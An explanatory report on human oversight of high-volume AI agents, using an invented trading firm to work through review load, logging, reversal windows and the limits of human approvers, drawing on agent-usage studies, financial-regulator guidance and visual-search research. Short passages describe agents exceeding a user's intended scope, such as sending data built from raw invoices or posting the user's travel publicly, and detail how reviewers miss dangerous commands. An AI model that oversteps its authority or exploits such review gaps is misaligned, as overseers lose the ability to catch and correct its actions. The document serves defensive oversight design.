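# Human oversight of high-volume AI agents: review capacity, supervision ratios and upkeep

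## Why the number of agent actions is a problem for oversight

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal by choosing and taking a series of actions with software tools. Businesses use agents to write code, answer customers, process documents and trade securities. Human oversight of an agent means that a person answerable for the results can see what it is doing, understand it and intervene. Office managers often oversee work by checking individual decisions, such as by approving a payment or reading a letter before it goes out. This is hard to do with agents, because one agent can take hundreds or thousands of actions a day and an organisation can run many at once.

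Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported that over 150,000 customers of the US retail brokerage Robinhood had opened accounts for AI agents, and that agents were "transacting" on its platform nearly 30 million times a day. That is an average of about 200 transactions per account per day. Roberts does not define "transacting", so the count may include steps well short of a completed trade. Even if only one in ten were a trade, each customer would have to review about 20 trades a day on average.

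Firms have the same duty to supervise however many actions their agents take. Steve Randich, chief information officer of FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers, told a conference that firms' supervisory obligations stay the same when they use AI, according to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*.

### Agents and their actions

Unlike a chatbot that answers one question, an agent works in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes three repeated steps in which the agent plans how to make progress, acts with the available tools, and observes the outcome. The language model does the planning. A surrounding program, the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back in. Actions accumulate quickly because nobody has to type anything between passes. A developer can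 install a checkpoint in the harness to make the agent wait for a person.

An action is one step with an effect outside the model, such as a trade, a command, a payment or a message. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) instead counts tool calls, meaning each time the model uses an outside piece of software. Tool calls are convenient to count because Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, can observe them across thousands of customers without knowing how each customer built its agent. They are only a rough measure of actions because they include steps that change nothing, such as looking up a share price, as well as steps that commit money, such as submitting an order.

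Many organisations still keep agent runs short. Pan and colleagues studied 86 deployed systems and found that 68% run at most ten steps before a person intervenes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites this result as evidence of how much current deployments rely on human attention. Oversight becomes difficult when an agent has to run for much longer than that to be useful.

### Approving, watching and auditing

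A person can oversee an agent's action before it takes effect, while the agent is working, or afterwards. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) includes these positions in a five-level scale based on the user's role. At the fourth level, the user is an approver, whom the agent consults when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs permission. At the fifth, the user is an observer, who can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch.

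Of the three oversight methods, approval happens earliest and takes the most time. The agent stops at a prompt and waits while a person reviews the action carefully, then allows or refuses it. In a market, the price may move during the wait, which can change the decision. Approval is also the only one of the three methods that can prevent a harmful action altogether, provided that the reviewer examines it. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which raises doubt about how many they read. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) concludes that where approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the firm's written policy grants it.

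Watching an agent at work takes continuous attention, even when nothing goes wrong. The supervisor has to keep track of what the agent is doing, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) stresses that this means following a large and mixed stream of information. The attention required therefore rises with the number of agents, even if none of them ever asks for permission. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) argues that detailed supervision may be feasible with one agent, but that a supervisor of hundreds mainly has to decide which ones to look at.

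A person monitoring an agent can stop the rest of a bad sequence of actions, but the action that raised the alarm has usually taken effect already. Under Robinhood's *Friday Agent Agreement*, for example, a customer who pauses an automated task stops new instructions, but any order that Robinhood has already received from the agent still stands. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* also warns customers that AI-driven strategies may be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time". *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) surveyed 30 deployed agents and found five that users could not easily interrupt or steer between sending a request and receiving the result.

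Of the three, auditing takes the least effort per action. The reviewer chooses when to read the record, can examine only a sample, and does not delay the agent's work. The reviewer cannot undo an action that has become final, but can reverse one that is still inside its reversal window, the time within which someone can stop or undo it without unacceptable expense or disruption. The reviewer can also prevent repetition by narrowing the agent's permissions or correcting its instructions. Auditing requires a usable record of what the agent did.

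### A trading firm as an example

The examples from here on use one fictitious firm, and all of its numbers are invented. The firm uses a trade execution agent. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert's note on how FINRA's member firms use agents, describes this as a system that analyses market conditions, generates strategies and carries out transactions under varying degrees of human oversight.

The agent makes 300 trades in a 6.5-hour session, or one every 78 seconds. This pace is fast but plausible, since Robinhood's agreement allows automated tasks to run as often as every minute. That would mean 390 runs in a session of the same length, and each run may place one or more trades.

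A competent reviewer at the firm needs 3 minutes to understand a trade well enough to refuse it. In that time, the reviewer reads the order and the agent's recorded reason for it, checks the price, and compares the resulting position with the firm's limits. Reviewing all 300 trades this way takes 15 hours. A reviewer who worked without a break from the opening bell to the close would finish 130, and the other 170 would either wait or go through after only a glance.

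The firm runs ten such agents. Together they make 3,000 trades a session, or one every 7.8 seconds on average. Carefully reviewing every trade takes 150 hours, so the firm would need 24 people doing nothing else from open to close.

### Three quantities called an "oversight ratio"

Suppose that a client asks the firm for its oversight ratio. An honest manager could answer with any of three numbers.

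The supervision ratio is the number of agents for which one person is responsible at once. Review coverage is the share of all actions that someone or something examines, before or after they take effect. The load ratio is the number of reviews demanded divided by the number of careful reviews that the available staff can do. A value above 1 means that some reviews are rushed, late or skipped. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) uses the related terms oversight demand and oversight capacity, and warns that an organisation may have the capacity and still not use it, to save money or through neglect. A load ratio below 1 therefore means that staff have enough capacity for careful review, but doesn't prove that they did it.

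The table gives all three values for different ways of overseeing the same ten agents. Its figures are based on each reviewer doing 130 careful reviews a session, a maximum that no one would reach day after day.

| Arrangement | Supervision ratio | Review coverage | Load ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten reviewers, one per agent, approve every trade | 1 agent per person | 100% on paper | 3,000 ÷ 1,300 = 2.3 |
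| One reviewer decides on 120 trades that the agents escalate; nobody examines the rest | 10 agents per person | 4% | 120 ÷ 130 = 0.9 |
| An automated reviewer examines every trade and escalates 120 to one person | 10 agents per person | 100% | 120 ÷ 130 = 0.9 |

With ten reviewers, the firm has its most impressive oversight figures, one person per agent and approval of every trade, but the load ratio shows that the reviewers have too little time. Each has 78 seconds for a review that takes 3 minutes, so they must either review superficially or review properly and reach only 43% of the trades.

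With one reviewer and 120 escalated trades, the load ratio is a comfortable 0.9, and the reviewer can spend the full 3 minutes on each case. The other 2,880 trades go through without human review. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm those trades could do to the firm and how well the agents choose what to escalate, neither of which the load ratio measures.

Adding an automated reviewer, a program that allows, blocks or escalates actions in a person's place, lifts coverage back to 100% at no cost to the human reviewer. But coverage counts a program's check of a trade exactly as it counts a careful human review. An automated reviewer that missed half of the bad trades would produce the same table row as one that missed almost none. The missing number is the catch rate, the share of harmful or wrong actions that a reviewer stops. (All of these are also averages over a session.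 Trades come in bursts, so a queue can form even at a load ratio below 1.)

### How people oversee agents in practice

There is little evidence on what supervisors do in practice. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most work on the subject is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. Anthropic's autonomy study, published on 18 February 2026, instead uses records of real use from late 2025 to early 2026. It draws on 998,481 tool calls sampled from the company's public API and on interactive sessions of Claude Code.

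During that period, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By about 750 sessions, the share had passed 40%. On its own, this looks like people giving up on oversight as they get used to the tool.

But interruptions also rose with experience. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes or asks a question, or the user stops it.

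Both trends can hold at once because users can control an agent either by approving its commands or by interrupting it. Someone who approves each command can object at the prompt and seldom needs to interrupt, but once the prompts are switched off, interrupting is the only way to object. Anthropic interprets the figures as a shift from approving to watching, and infers that experienced users keep up some form of active monitoring. But it also suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more human input, and that part of the rise in automatic approval may come from people changing a default they never wanted.

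The sample from the public interface shows a similar pattern. Some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. One likely reason, according to Anthropic, is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. These percentages are upper bounds because the researchers used Claude to classify the calls, and it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

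These interruptions may not mean that oversight is effective. Even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns alone, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. People also interrupt mainly for reasons other than preventing harm. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%), and some users stopped it because they had already got enough help. The study does not measure how many harmful actions the interruptions caught, and the amount of checking people do is weak evidence of how much they catch. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an experiment with 36 participants, people ran tests and inspected the agent's output but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed level across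 tasks even as their success at finding defects varied.

The study has other limits, most of which Anthropic acknowledges. It covers one company's models, and the findings on experience come from a single product that people use overwhelmingly for software engineering. The researchers could not see any human review that customers did downstream. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated reviewer the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, so the climb from 20% to 40% reflects habits formed under the earlier default. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in its recommendation that regulators not require a person to approve every action.

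The results are an especially uncertain guide to finance, which made up no more than a few percent of the tool calls. Anthropic also could not tell whether the trades Claude ordered were ever executed. Programmers can test code before they release it, so it is fairly safe to let an agent run and correct its mistakes later. At the trading firm, a supervisor who interrupts an agent after a bad order may find that the order has already been filled.

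## Counting an agent's actions and sorting them by consequence

To decide which actions need human oversight, a firm has to know what its agents do and how much of it can be undone. The first step is to choose what to count.

### Choosing the unit

Suppose the trading agent makes about 20 tool calls for each trade, mostly to look up prices and check holdings. Its 300 trades carry out 15 instructions from the firm's managers, such as to build up a holding in one company by noon, and all 15 belong to one plan for the day. A reviewer could then count the same session as about 6,000 tool calls, 300 trades, 15 instructions or one plan.

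| Unit | Number per session | Review time at 3 minutes each | What a reviewer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | 6,000 | 300 hours | Mostly steps that change nothing |
| Trade | 300 | 15 hours | Each commitment of money |
| Task (one instruction) | 15 | 45 minutes | Whether the agent did what the manager asked |
| Plan | 1 | 3 minutes | What the agent intends to do |

Reviewing a day's plan would take more than 3 minutes, but even an hour would be only a fifteenth of the time needed to review the trades individually. A firm can make its review load look small by counting larger units, so any oversight figure should include its unit. Published figures can mislead in the same way. The Information reported that some Robinhood customers appeared to use their agent accounts mainly for research, so the number of accounts is a poor guide to the number of trades.

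For approvals, the most useful unit is the smallest step that commits the firm to something. At the trading firm, that is the order, counted when the agent submits it. Counting completed purchases would be misleading because one order can go through in several pieces, and a reviewer can't refuse a purchase that is already complete.

Approving a whole plan can work if the plan limits the actions that follow. In *SARC*, a working paper on building rules into the software around an agent, Besanson (2026) asks designers to limit both the single action and the plan, including a maximum number of steps before the program forces a stop. Approving a plan to "reduce risk" would allow almost any action, but a plan to buy up to $400,000 of one company's shares by noon, in orders of at most $20,000, sets limits that the software can check each order against.

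### What the log has to hold

Whatever the unit, a reviewer who arrives later depends on the record. Robinhood (2026) told customers that if a trade or payment looks wrong, its support staff can compare what the customer asked the agent to do with what the agent did. For the trading firm to do the same, its log needs at least six things for each trade:

- the action: the security, the quantity, whether the agent bought or sold, and when;
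- the inputs: the prices, holdings and messages that the agent had read, with the time of each, because an old price can explain a bad order;
- the authority: the instruction and the permission under which the agent acted;
- the model version, along with the prompt and the harness settings;
- the outcome: the price obtained, and any later cancellation or correction;
- who or what allowed it: a named person, an automated reviewer or a standing rule.

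Several of these match suggestions in *GenAI*, a new section of FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA suggests that firms may store prompts and outputs and track which model version they used and when. The person's name matters because, as Randich said in the talk IT Brew covered, firms need people who are accountable for AI processes and look at the results.

Besanson proposes a stricter test, under which an auditor should be able to work out, for every action in the record, which rules applied, where the software checked them, what each check found and what happened next. A log that records only refusals would fail, since a trade that passed an exposure check would look the same as one that skipped it.

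The harness should write this record, not the model. The model's stated reason for a trade is worth keeping, but only as the model's account. FINRA warns that complicated, multi-step reasoning can make an agent's outcomes hard to trace or explain.

### FINRA's guidance on agents

FINRA's list of agent risks includes auditability, autonomy and scope. The autonomy risk is that an agent acts without human validation and approval, and the scope risk is that it goes beyond the user's "actual or intended scope and authority". An agent's actual authority can be broader than its user intended. If it has permission to trade any share, it can buy one that the user never had in mind, and a log that shows only the permission would not reveal the problem.

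FINRA suggests that firms consider where to place human oversight, how to track agents' actions and decisions, and how to restrict them. It does not set a number of reviews, a share of actions that a person must check or a maximum number of agents per supervisor. Its binding rule on supervision, Rule 3110, requires a reasonably designed system tailored to the firm's business. Ruppert's January 2026 post expressly creates no new requirements. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* still described strong logging and audit capabilities as emerging baseline expectations.

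FINRA has since published a proposal for a similar problem of volume, in communications with the public rather than trades. At present, a principal (a qualified supervisor registered with FINRA) must approve most retail communications before a firm uses them. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026), of 9 July, acknowledges that this requirement is hard to apply to AI-generated material, partly because of its potential speed and volume. FINRA proposes that each firm decide, in written procedures, which categories need approval before use. Firms that don't review everything beforehand would have to train staff, check that they follow the procedures and keep evidence of this. Comments were due by 11 September 2026.

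Other authorities have not set a number of reviews either. In October 2026, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) said that its examiners would look at firms' procedures for monitoring AI in trading functions, according to The National Law Review's *When the Call Is Coming From Inside the Machine*. New guidance from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority gives examples of good and poor practice but no prescriptive requirements, according to the law firm Dechert (2026). Foster and Sherman (2026), two members of the US House of Representatives, wrote to the SEC in June to ask for its views on trading by agents, which they said raised serious questions about brokers' responsibilities. The trading firm therefore has to choose its own number of reviews and be able to defend it.

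### Sorting by consequence

FINRA's proposal includes a list of eight factors for deciding which communications need approval first. They include the complexity of the product and the firm's familiarity with it, the intended audience, the means of distribution and any history of problems. These bear on how new the activity is and whom it affects outside the firm. For actions that commit money, the firm also has to consider how much it could lose and whether it could undo the action. It can sort each kind of action by asking:

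1. How large is the worst plausible loss? The average loss is a poor guide because most trades do no harm.
2. How long does the firm have to reverse the action, and how long would a person need to notice the problem and respond?
3. Could customers or other outsiders bear the harm? They may have had no say in whether to take the risk.
4. Has the agent done this before, with this model version and in similar market conditions?

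The firm sorts trades by possible loss as well as reversibility. Almost every completed trade is strictly irreversible, so a rule based on reversibility alone would require approval for all 300. A person must approve a trade beforehand when the possible loss is serious and the reversal window is shorter than the time needed to respond. If the loss is serious but there is time to respond, an alert is enough. If the firm could easily bear the loss, it leaves the trade to later audit. Harm to outsiders moves an action up one class. So does novelty, because the firm's loss estimates are least reliable for new kinds of action. Since reviewers can disagree about risk, the firm writes its thresholds as numbers.

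Besanson makes a similar division. Software enforces hard rules before or during an action and checks soft ones during or afterwards. Cases that need a person go to someone who must answer by a deadline based on how long the action can be reversed. The harness also needs a default for when nobody answers. For a trade that requires prior approval, the safe default is usually refusal.

A low error rate alone is not enough to put an action in a lower-consequence class. FINRA also proposes letting firms file certain comparisons of investment funds' performance within 10 business days after first use, rather than before it. One reason it gives is that only about 13% of such filings from 2023 to 2025 (176 of 1,315) failed to comply. That percentage doesn't measure how much harm each mistake does, and an investor could act on a misleading comparison before the firm has to file it.

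### Estimating the reversal window

To estimate a reversal window, the firm identifies the event after which undoing the action would cost too much and measures how soon that event can happen. It should use a short but realistic time rather than the average, since half the cases may be faster.

**A trade.** The firm can cancel an order until it goes through, which may take less than a second for a widely traded share. After that, the firm can only make the opposite trade at the current price, so the window depends on how much it will pay to get out. Suppose that it accepts a cost of $500. Buying a share and selling it at once costs 0.05% of the trade's value, because buyers pay slightly more than sellers receive. The price also moves while the supervisor is deciding. If price changes are random, their typical size grows with the square root of time, and the window in minutes is:

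t = 390 × ((500 − 0.0005V) ÷ (2 × 0.02 × V))²

Here V is the value of the trade in dollars and 390 is the number of minutes in the session. The share's volatility, the standard deviation of its price change over a session, is 0.02. The 2 in front of it is a safety margin that allows for a move of two standard deviations.

The window is 22 minutes for a $50,000 trade, 4.9 minutes for a $100,000 trade and 59 seconds for a $200,000 trade. A supervisor who takes 1 minute to notice an alert, 3 minutes to review the trade and 30 seconds to reverse it needs 4.5 minutes in total. Alerts are therefore useful for trades up to about $100,000, and larger trades need approval first. The formula overestimates the window when news makes prices jump. Selling the shares also does not undo a breach of a client's instructions.

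Alerts also depend on someone being there to read them. Robinhood sends customers a push notification for every trade and lets them disconnect the agent at any time, according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*. A customer who sees the notification an hour later is still responsible for every trade the agent made in the meantime.

The window for undoing an email normally closes when the message leaves the firm. A second email can correct a wrong price but cannot take back a confidential document. The firm can create a ten-minute window by holding the agent's outgoing messages for that long.

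The window for undoing a code change closes when the new code first does something that restoring the old code cannot reverse, such as placing an order or overwriting customer records. That may be hours away if the firm releases changes overnight, or minutes away if they go live automatically. The window looks longer than it is because developers who use version control can restore the earlier code at almost any time.

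How long a firm has to reverse the deletion of a database depends on its backups. If it copies the database every midnight and keeps each copy for 30 days, it has up to 30 days to recover the older data, but may immediately lose everything entered since midnight. If the agent also has permission to delete the backups, the firm could have no time to recover any of the data. Staff should rehearse a restoration and time it, because the business may be unable to work until the database is restored.

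### Adding up small actions

Sorting trades one by one misses harm that builds up across them. Suppose the agent makes 200 purchases of $15,000 each, all in computer chip makers. Each purchase is well below the $100,000 threshold, and the firm would lose only $750 on it if the price fell 5%. Together the purchases form a $3 million position, which would lose $150,000 from the same fall. A reviewer who carefully examined each purchase on its own could find nothing wrong and miss the combined risk.

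The firm therefore adds running totals to the checks on each trade. The most important is total exposure, the amount that it has at stake in one company or sector. The harness adds the proposed trade to existing holdings and to any orders still waiting to go through, then compares the sum with a limit. With a limit of $1 million per sector, the 67th chip purchase would trigger a review. The reviewer then makes one decision about the position instead of 67 about its parts. The firm also needs a total for all ten agents, since each could hold $900,000 of chip shares within its own limit while the firm held $9 million. (A hard limit could block the purchase outright, but here the total only determines who looks at it.)

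The number of actions per hour can reveal a malfunction before the exposure becomes large. The agent normally makes about 46 trades an hour. If the rate doubles, the agent may be repeating an order because it never received confirmation of the first.

Counting consecutive actions of the same kind can expose a similar fault, but long runs also occur by chance. If purchases and sales were equally likely and independent, about a quarter of 300-trade sessions would include at least ten purchases or ten sales in a row, and fewer than one in 100 would include a run of at least 15. An agent building up a holding will also make long runs of purchases for a good reason, so its own past sessions are a better basis than chance alone for setting the threshold at which a run is flagged.

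FINRA's current rules on communications already contain a cumulative threshold. A written message sent to 25 or fewer retail customers within 30 days is correspondence, which a firm can review under its own procedures. If the message goes to more than 25 in that period, it is a retail communication and generally needs a principal's approval before use. An agent that sends the same message to one customer at a time could exceed the threshold without any single email looking unusual.

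To apply such rules, software has to judge each action in light of the earlier ones. Besanson discusses a proposal by Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy in which a rule calculates the probability of a violation from the agent's identity, its steps so far, the proposed next step and the state of the organisation. Besanson also ran a simulated purchasing task 50 times with different random seeds. One response, slowing the agent down after checks on completed actions, cut what the paper calls "soft-window overages" by 89.5% compared with relying on machine-readable rules alone. Besanson attributes the gain to the choice and placement of the response and says the simulation does not estimate performance in real purchasing.

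### Sorting the 300 trades

The firm can now sort a typical session. The harness works down the table and puts each trade in the first class that fits.

| Class | Trades | Which trades |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves before execution | 12 | 5 above $100,000; 3 in thinly traded shares that would be hard to sell again; 2 in a type of security new to the agent; 2 that would take total exposure past a limit |
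| An alert goes to a person as the trade executes | 18 | 11 from $50,000 to $100,000; 4 that take exposure above 80% of a limit; 3 during an unusually fast hour or long run |
| Audit only | 270 | All others |

The thresholds strongly affect the workload. If the firm required approval for every trade of $50,000 or more, 23 trades would need it instead of 12. Across ten agents, that would be 230 approvals, which would take 11.5 hours to review carefully, while the session lasts 6.5 hours.

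With the thresholds in the table, the ten agents send 120 trades to a person for approval, which takes 6 hours. One reviewer would then have 30 minutes left for 180 alerts, or 10 seconds each. That may be enough to notice an alert but not to judge the trade. A full 3-minute review of each would take another 9 hours, so the firm needs more reviewers or fewer alerts.

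## How much a human reviewer can check

To staff its reviews, the trading firm needs to know how many trades one person can examine properly in a day. The calculation is a single division:

reviewer capacity = usable minutes ÷ careful-review time

After breaks, handovers, meetings and writing up refusals, a reviewer at the firm has about 5 hours of the 6.5-hour session left for reviews. At 3 minutes per trade, those 300 usable minutes allow 100 careful reviews a day. One agent making 300 trades a day would therefore occupy three reviewers, and ten such agents would occupy 30.

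The earlier maximum of 130 reviews assumed that the reviewer never left the screen. A more realistic maximum is 100. The ten agents send 120 trades for approval, so a single reviewer's load ratio rises from 0.9 to 1.2. That is too much work even before the reviewer opens any of the 180 alerts.

### Estimating the two numbers

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), airport staff who search X-ray images of cabin baggage should normally do so for no more than 20 minutes at a time, and then view no images for at least 10 minutes. The same schedule at the trading firm would leave 260 minutes for reviews, enough for 86 trades, though reviewers could do other work between sessions.

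The evidence for the 20-minute limit is thin. Buser (2023), *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, reports that screeners in a laboratory study maintained their performance for an hour, with or without breaks. In a four-month field study at a European airport, detection of prohibited items declined over time only when screeners had many images to examine per minute. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss aviation security research centre, describes an earlier airport study in which detection began to fall after ten minutes, also under a high workload. Reviewing trades is a different task, but these results suggest that the firm should worry about the pace of reviews at least as much as the length of a shift.

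A firm can estimate how long it takes to review a trade carefully by timing competent reviewers on past trades, including some known to be bad. If the reviewers miss many of the bad trades, their reviews were too quick to count as careful. The estimate also depends on what the screen shows them.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied requests that look harmless on their own. In one example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent builds a file from the raw invoices, then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer can see the problem only by tracing where the file came from. In the study, 80 volunteers each used one of four screens to judge 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. The last column of the table is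 calculated from the median times.

| What the reviewer saw | Median time | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Decisions in 5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 16.3 seconds | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1,104 |
| Exact details of the action | 23.4 seconds | 56.7% | 10.0% | 769 |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 38.6 seconds | 67.5% | 12.5% | 466 |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked to the result | 33.2 seconds | 75.8% | 14.2% | 542 |

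Reviewers made the most decisions with the short description, but they approved more than half of the bad requests. It is uncertain whether linking the steps works better than listing them. The adjusted estimate is 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. Most of the improvement over the short description came from giving reviewers more information. Even with the best screen, reviewers missed about a quarter of the bad requests.

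Commercial products often give reviewers little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in production show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the agent's actions went through automatically, for example because a user had switched off the prompts to avoid answering hundreds in a session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. A request to run a setup script, for instance, looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

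### Anthropic's trial of human approval

The capacity formula gives the number of careful reviews a person could do. Anthropic tested how well people check in practice in a trial it published in August 2026. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

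The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer stopped 937 of them, or 89%. It stopped 800 that the testers approved, while the testers stopped only 6 that it allowed. By subtraction, the two checks together would still have let through 110 commands, or about one in ten.

People also did worse as sessions went on, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. A trade reviewer with 100 cases a day would reach 50 halfway through the day. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when each tester would see the dangerous command. If it didn't, some of the drop may be due to differences between testers, since people who approve quickly also get through more prompts.

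Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans. Plans come up less often than commands and are easier to read. Users can also reject a plan simply because they prefer a different approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch harmful plans.

With 1,053 testers, chance has little effect on the 13.6% (the 95% interval is about 12% to 16%). The greater difficulty is applying the result elsewhere. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results to explain why it was making the automated reviewer the default. In a blog post about the results, the software developer Simon Willison accepted that constant approval requests wear people down, but asked for more independent confirmation of the company's safety claims.

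The testers also had none of their own code at risk, and a supervisor responsible for a client's money may check more carefully. But people may also take more care when they know they are being evaluated, so the artificial setting could have raised or lowered the catch rate.

The comparison also lacks a false-alarm rate, the share of acceptable actions that each reviewer stops. A program that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053, but it would have been useless because it would also have stopped all legitimate work. The automated reviewer clearly doesn't block everything, but without false-alarm rates we can't tell how much legitimate work it stopped to reach 89%, or how that compares with the testers.

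Human reviewers had a much higher catch rate in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people without a software background approved or refused each of an agent's 18 actions in a simulated day. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants stopped 59.6% of those and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required. They spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 actions, or about 8 seconds per action.

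More than a third of the actions in Yan's study were bad, and the session ended after 18 decisions, so the higher rate does not mean that the participants were better reviewers. The result also depended on how objectionable each action seemed. Thirty of the 34 participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Some may have considered the call helpful, in which case they disagreed with the researcher about the limits of the task rather than overlooking a problem.

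Anthropic's trial is therefore good evidence that people working through a stream of mostly safe prompts will miss most of the dangerous ones. It is much weaker evidence about a trained reviewer who has 3 minutes, a full record and responsibility for the outcome, so the trading firm has to measure how well its own reviewers do under those conditions.

### Why scrutiny falls

Reviewers can become habituated to approval prompts, responding less to each one as the prompts repeat. After fifty harmless prompts, clicking "allow" becomes routine. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Firms should therefore be wary of treating a long run of approvals as a reason to stop asking.

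Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* lists it among several obstacles to oversight, along with anchoring, which makes people more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. (The paper also argues that long use of AI gradually erodes the skills reviewers need.) At the trading firm, a reviewer who starts with the agent's reason for a trade may look for ways to agree with it. The screen could show the order, the price and the firm's limits first, and reveal the agent's reason only after the reviewer has made a provisional decision.

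The third cause is that bad items are rare. People miss more of what they are searching for when it seldom appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues first tested this in visual search, where participants look for a target among other objects. Participants missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

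People appear to give up sooner when they expect to find nothing. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* describes how people searching for rare targets inspect less of each display before answering, which makes them faster but less accurate. They also raise fewer false alarms because they become less willing to report a target, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they put more weight on lapses of attention.

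Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal work of 14 specialist radiologists at a US hospital. Spreading the cases over nine months kept cancer rare, at about 1% of the images instead of the usual 0.3%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a single session of about three hours and missed 12%. Each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic was found by at least one of the six, and seven were found by all six.

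The researchers acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. In the second, the radiologists knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. That should have made them less careful, if anything, yet they did better. They raised somewhat more false alarms in the session with many cancers (27% against 20%), though the difference could be due to chance.

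Reviewing a trade differs from searching an image because it has definite steps, such as comparing the order with a limit, and a firm can see from the log whether someone skipped one. None of the visual-search experiments involved agents, but their pattern fits the studies of approval, since people did worst in Anthropic's trial, where each tester saw only one planted danger. The comparison is rough because the approval studies also differed in their participants, tasks and screens.

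Accuracy is also a useless measure of a reviewer when problems are rare. If one trade in 100 is bad, someone who approves everything without looking is right 99% of the time but catches none of the bad trades.

Researchers have had little success in countering people's tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes, including having two people search together and forcing everyone to answer more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that worked was inserting bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback, and this also increased false alarms. Disabling an approval button for 30 seconds is therefore unlikely to help much, because a reviewer can spend the time waiting.

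### Sign-off without review at Cigna

Reviewers can lose focus while trying to check, but an organisation can also arrange its work so that a person signs without checking at all. Many US states require a health insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used one system to deny over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

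A Cigna algorithm flagged claims for tests or procedures that a company list did not match to the patient's diagnosis. Former employees said doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patient files. One former Cigna doctor said it took about ten seconds to sign 50 denials. Another Cigna doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. That is about 3,000 per working day, as many decisions as the trading firm's ten agents make in a session. If each doctor carefully reviewed 100 claims a day, the same work would take 30 doctors.

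Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared these cases. It expected only 5% of people to appeal, so the doctors would probably hear about few of their mistakes. One patient who persisted, himself a doctor, got a $350 blood test covered seven months after he had it, once an outside reviewer found it medically necessary. A firm that judges its reviewers by complaints could likewise miss most of their errors.

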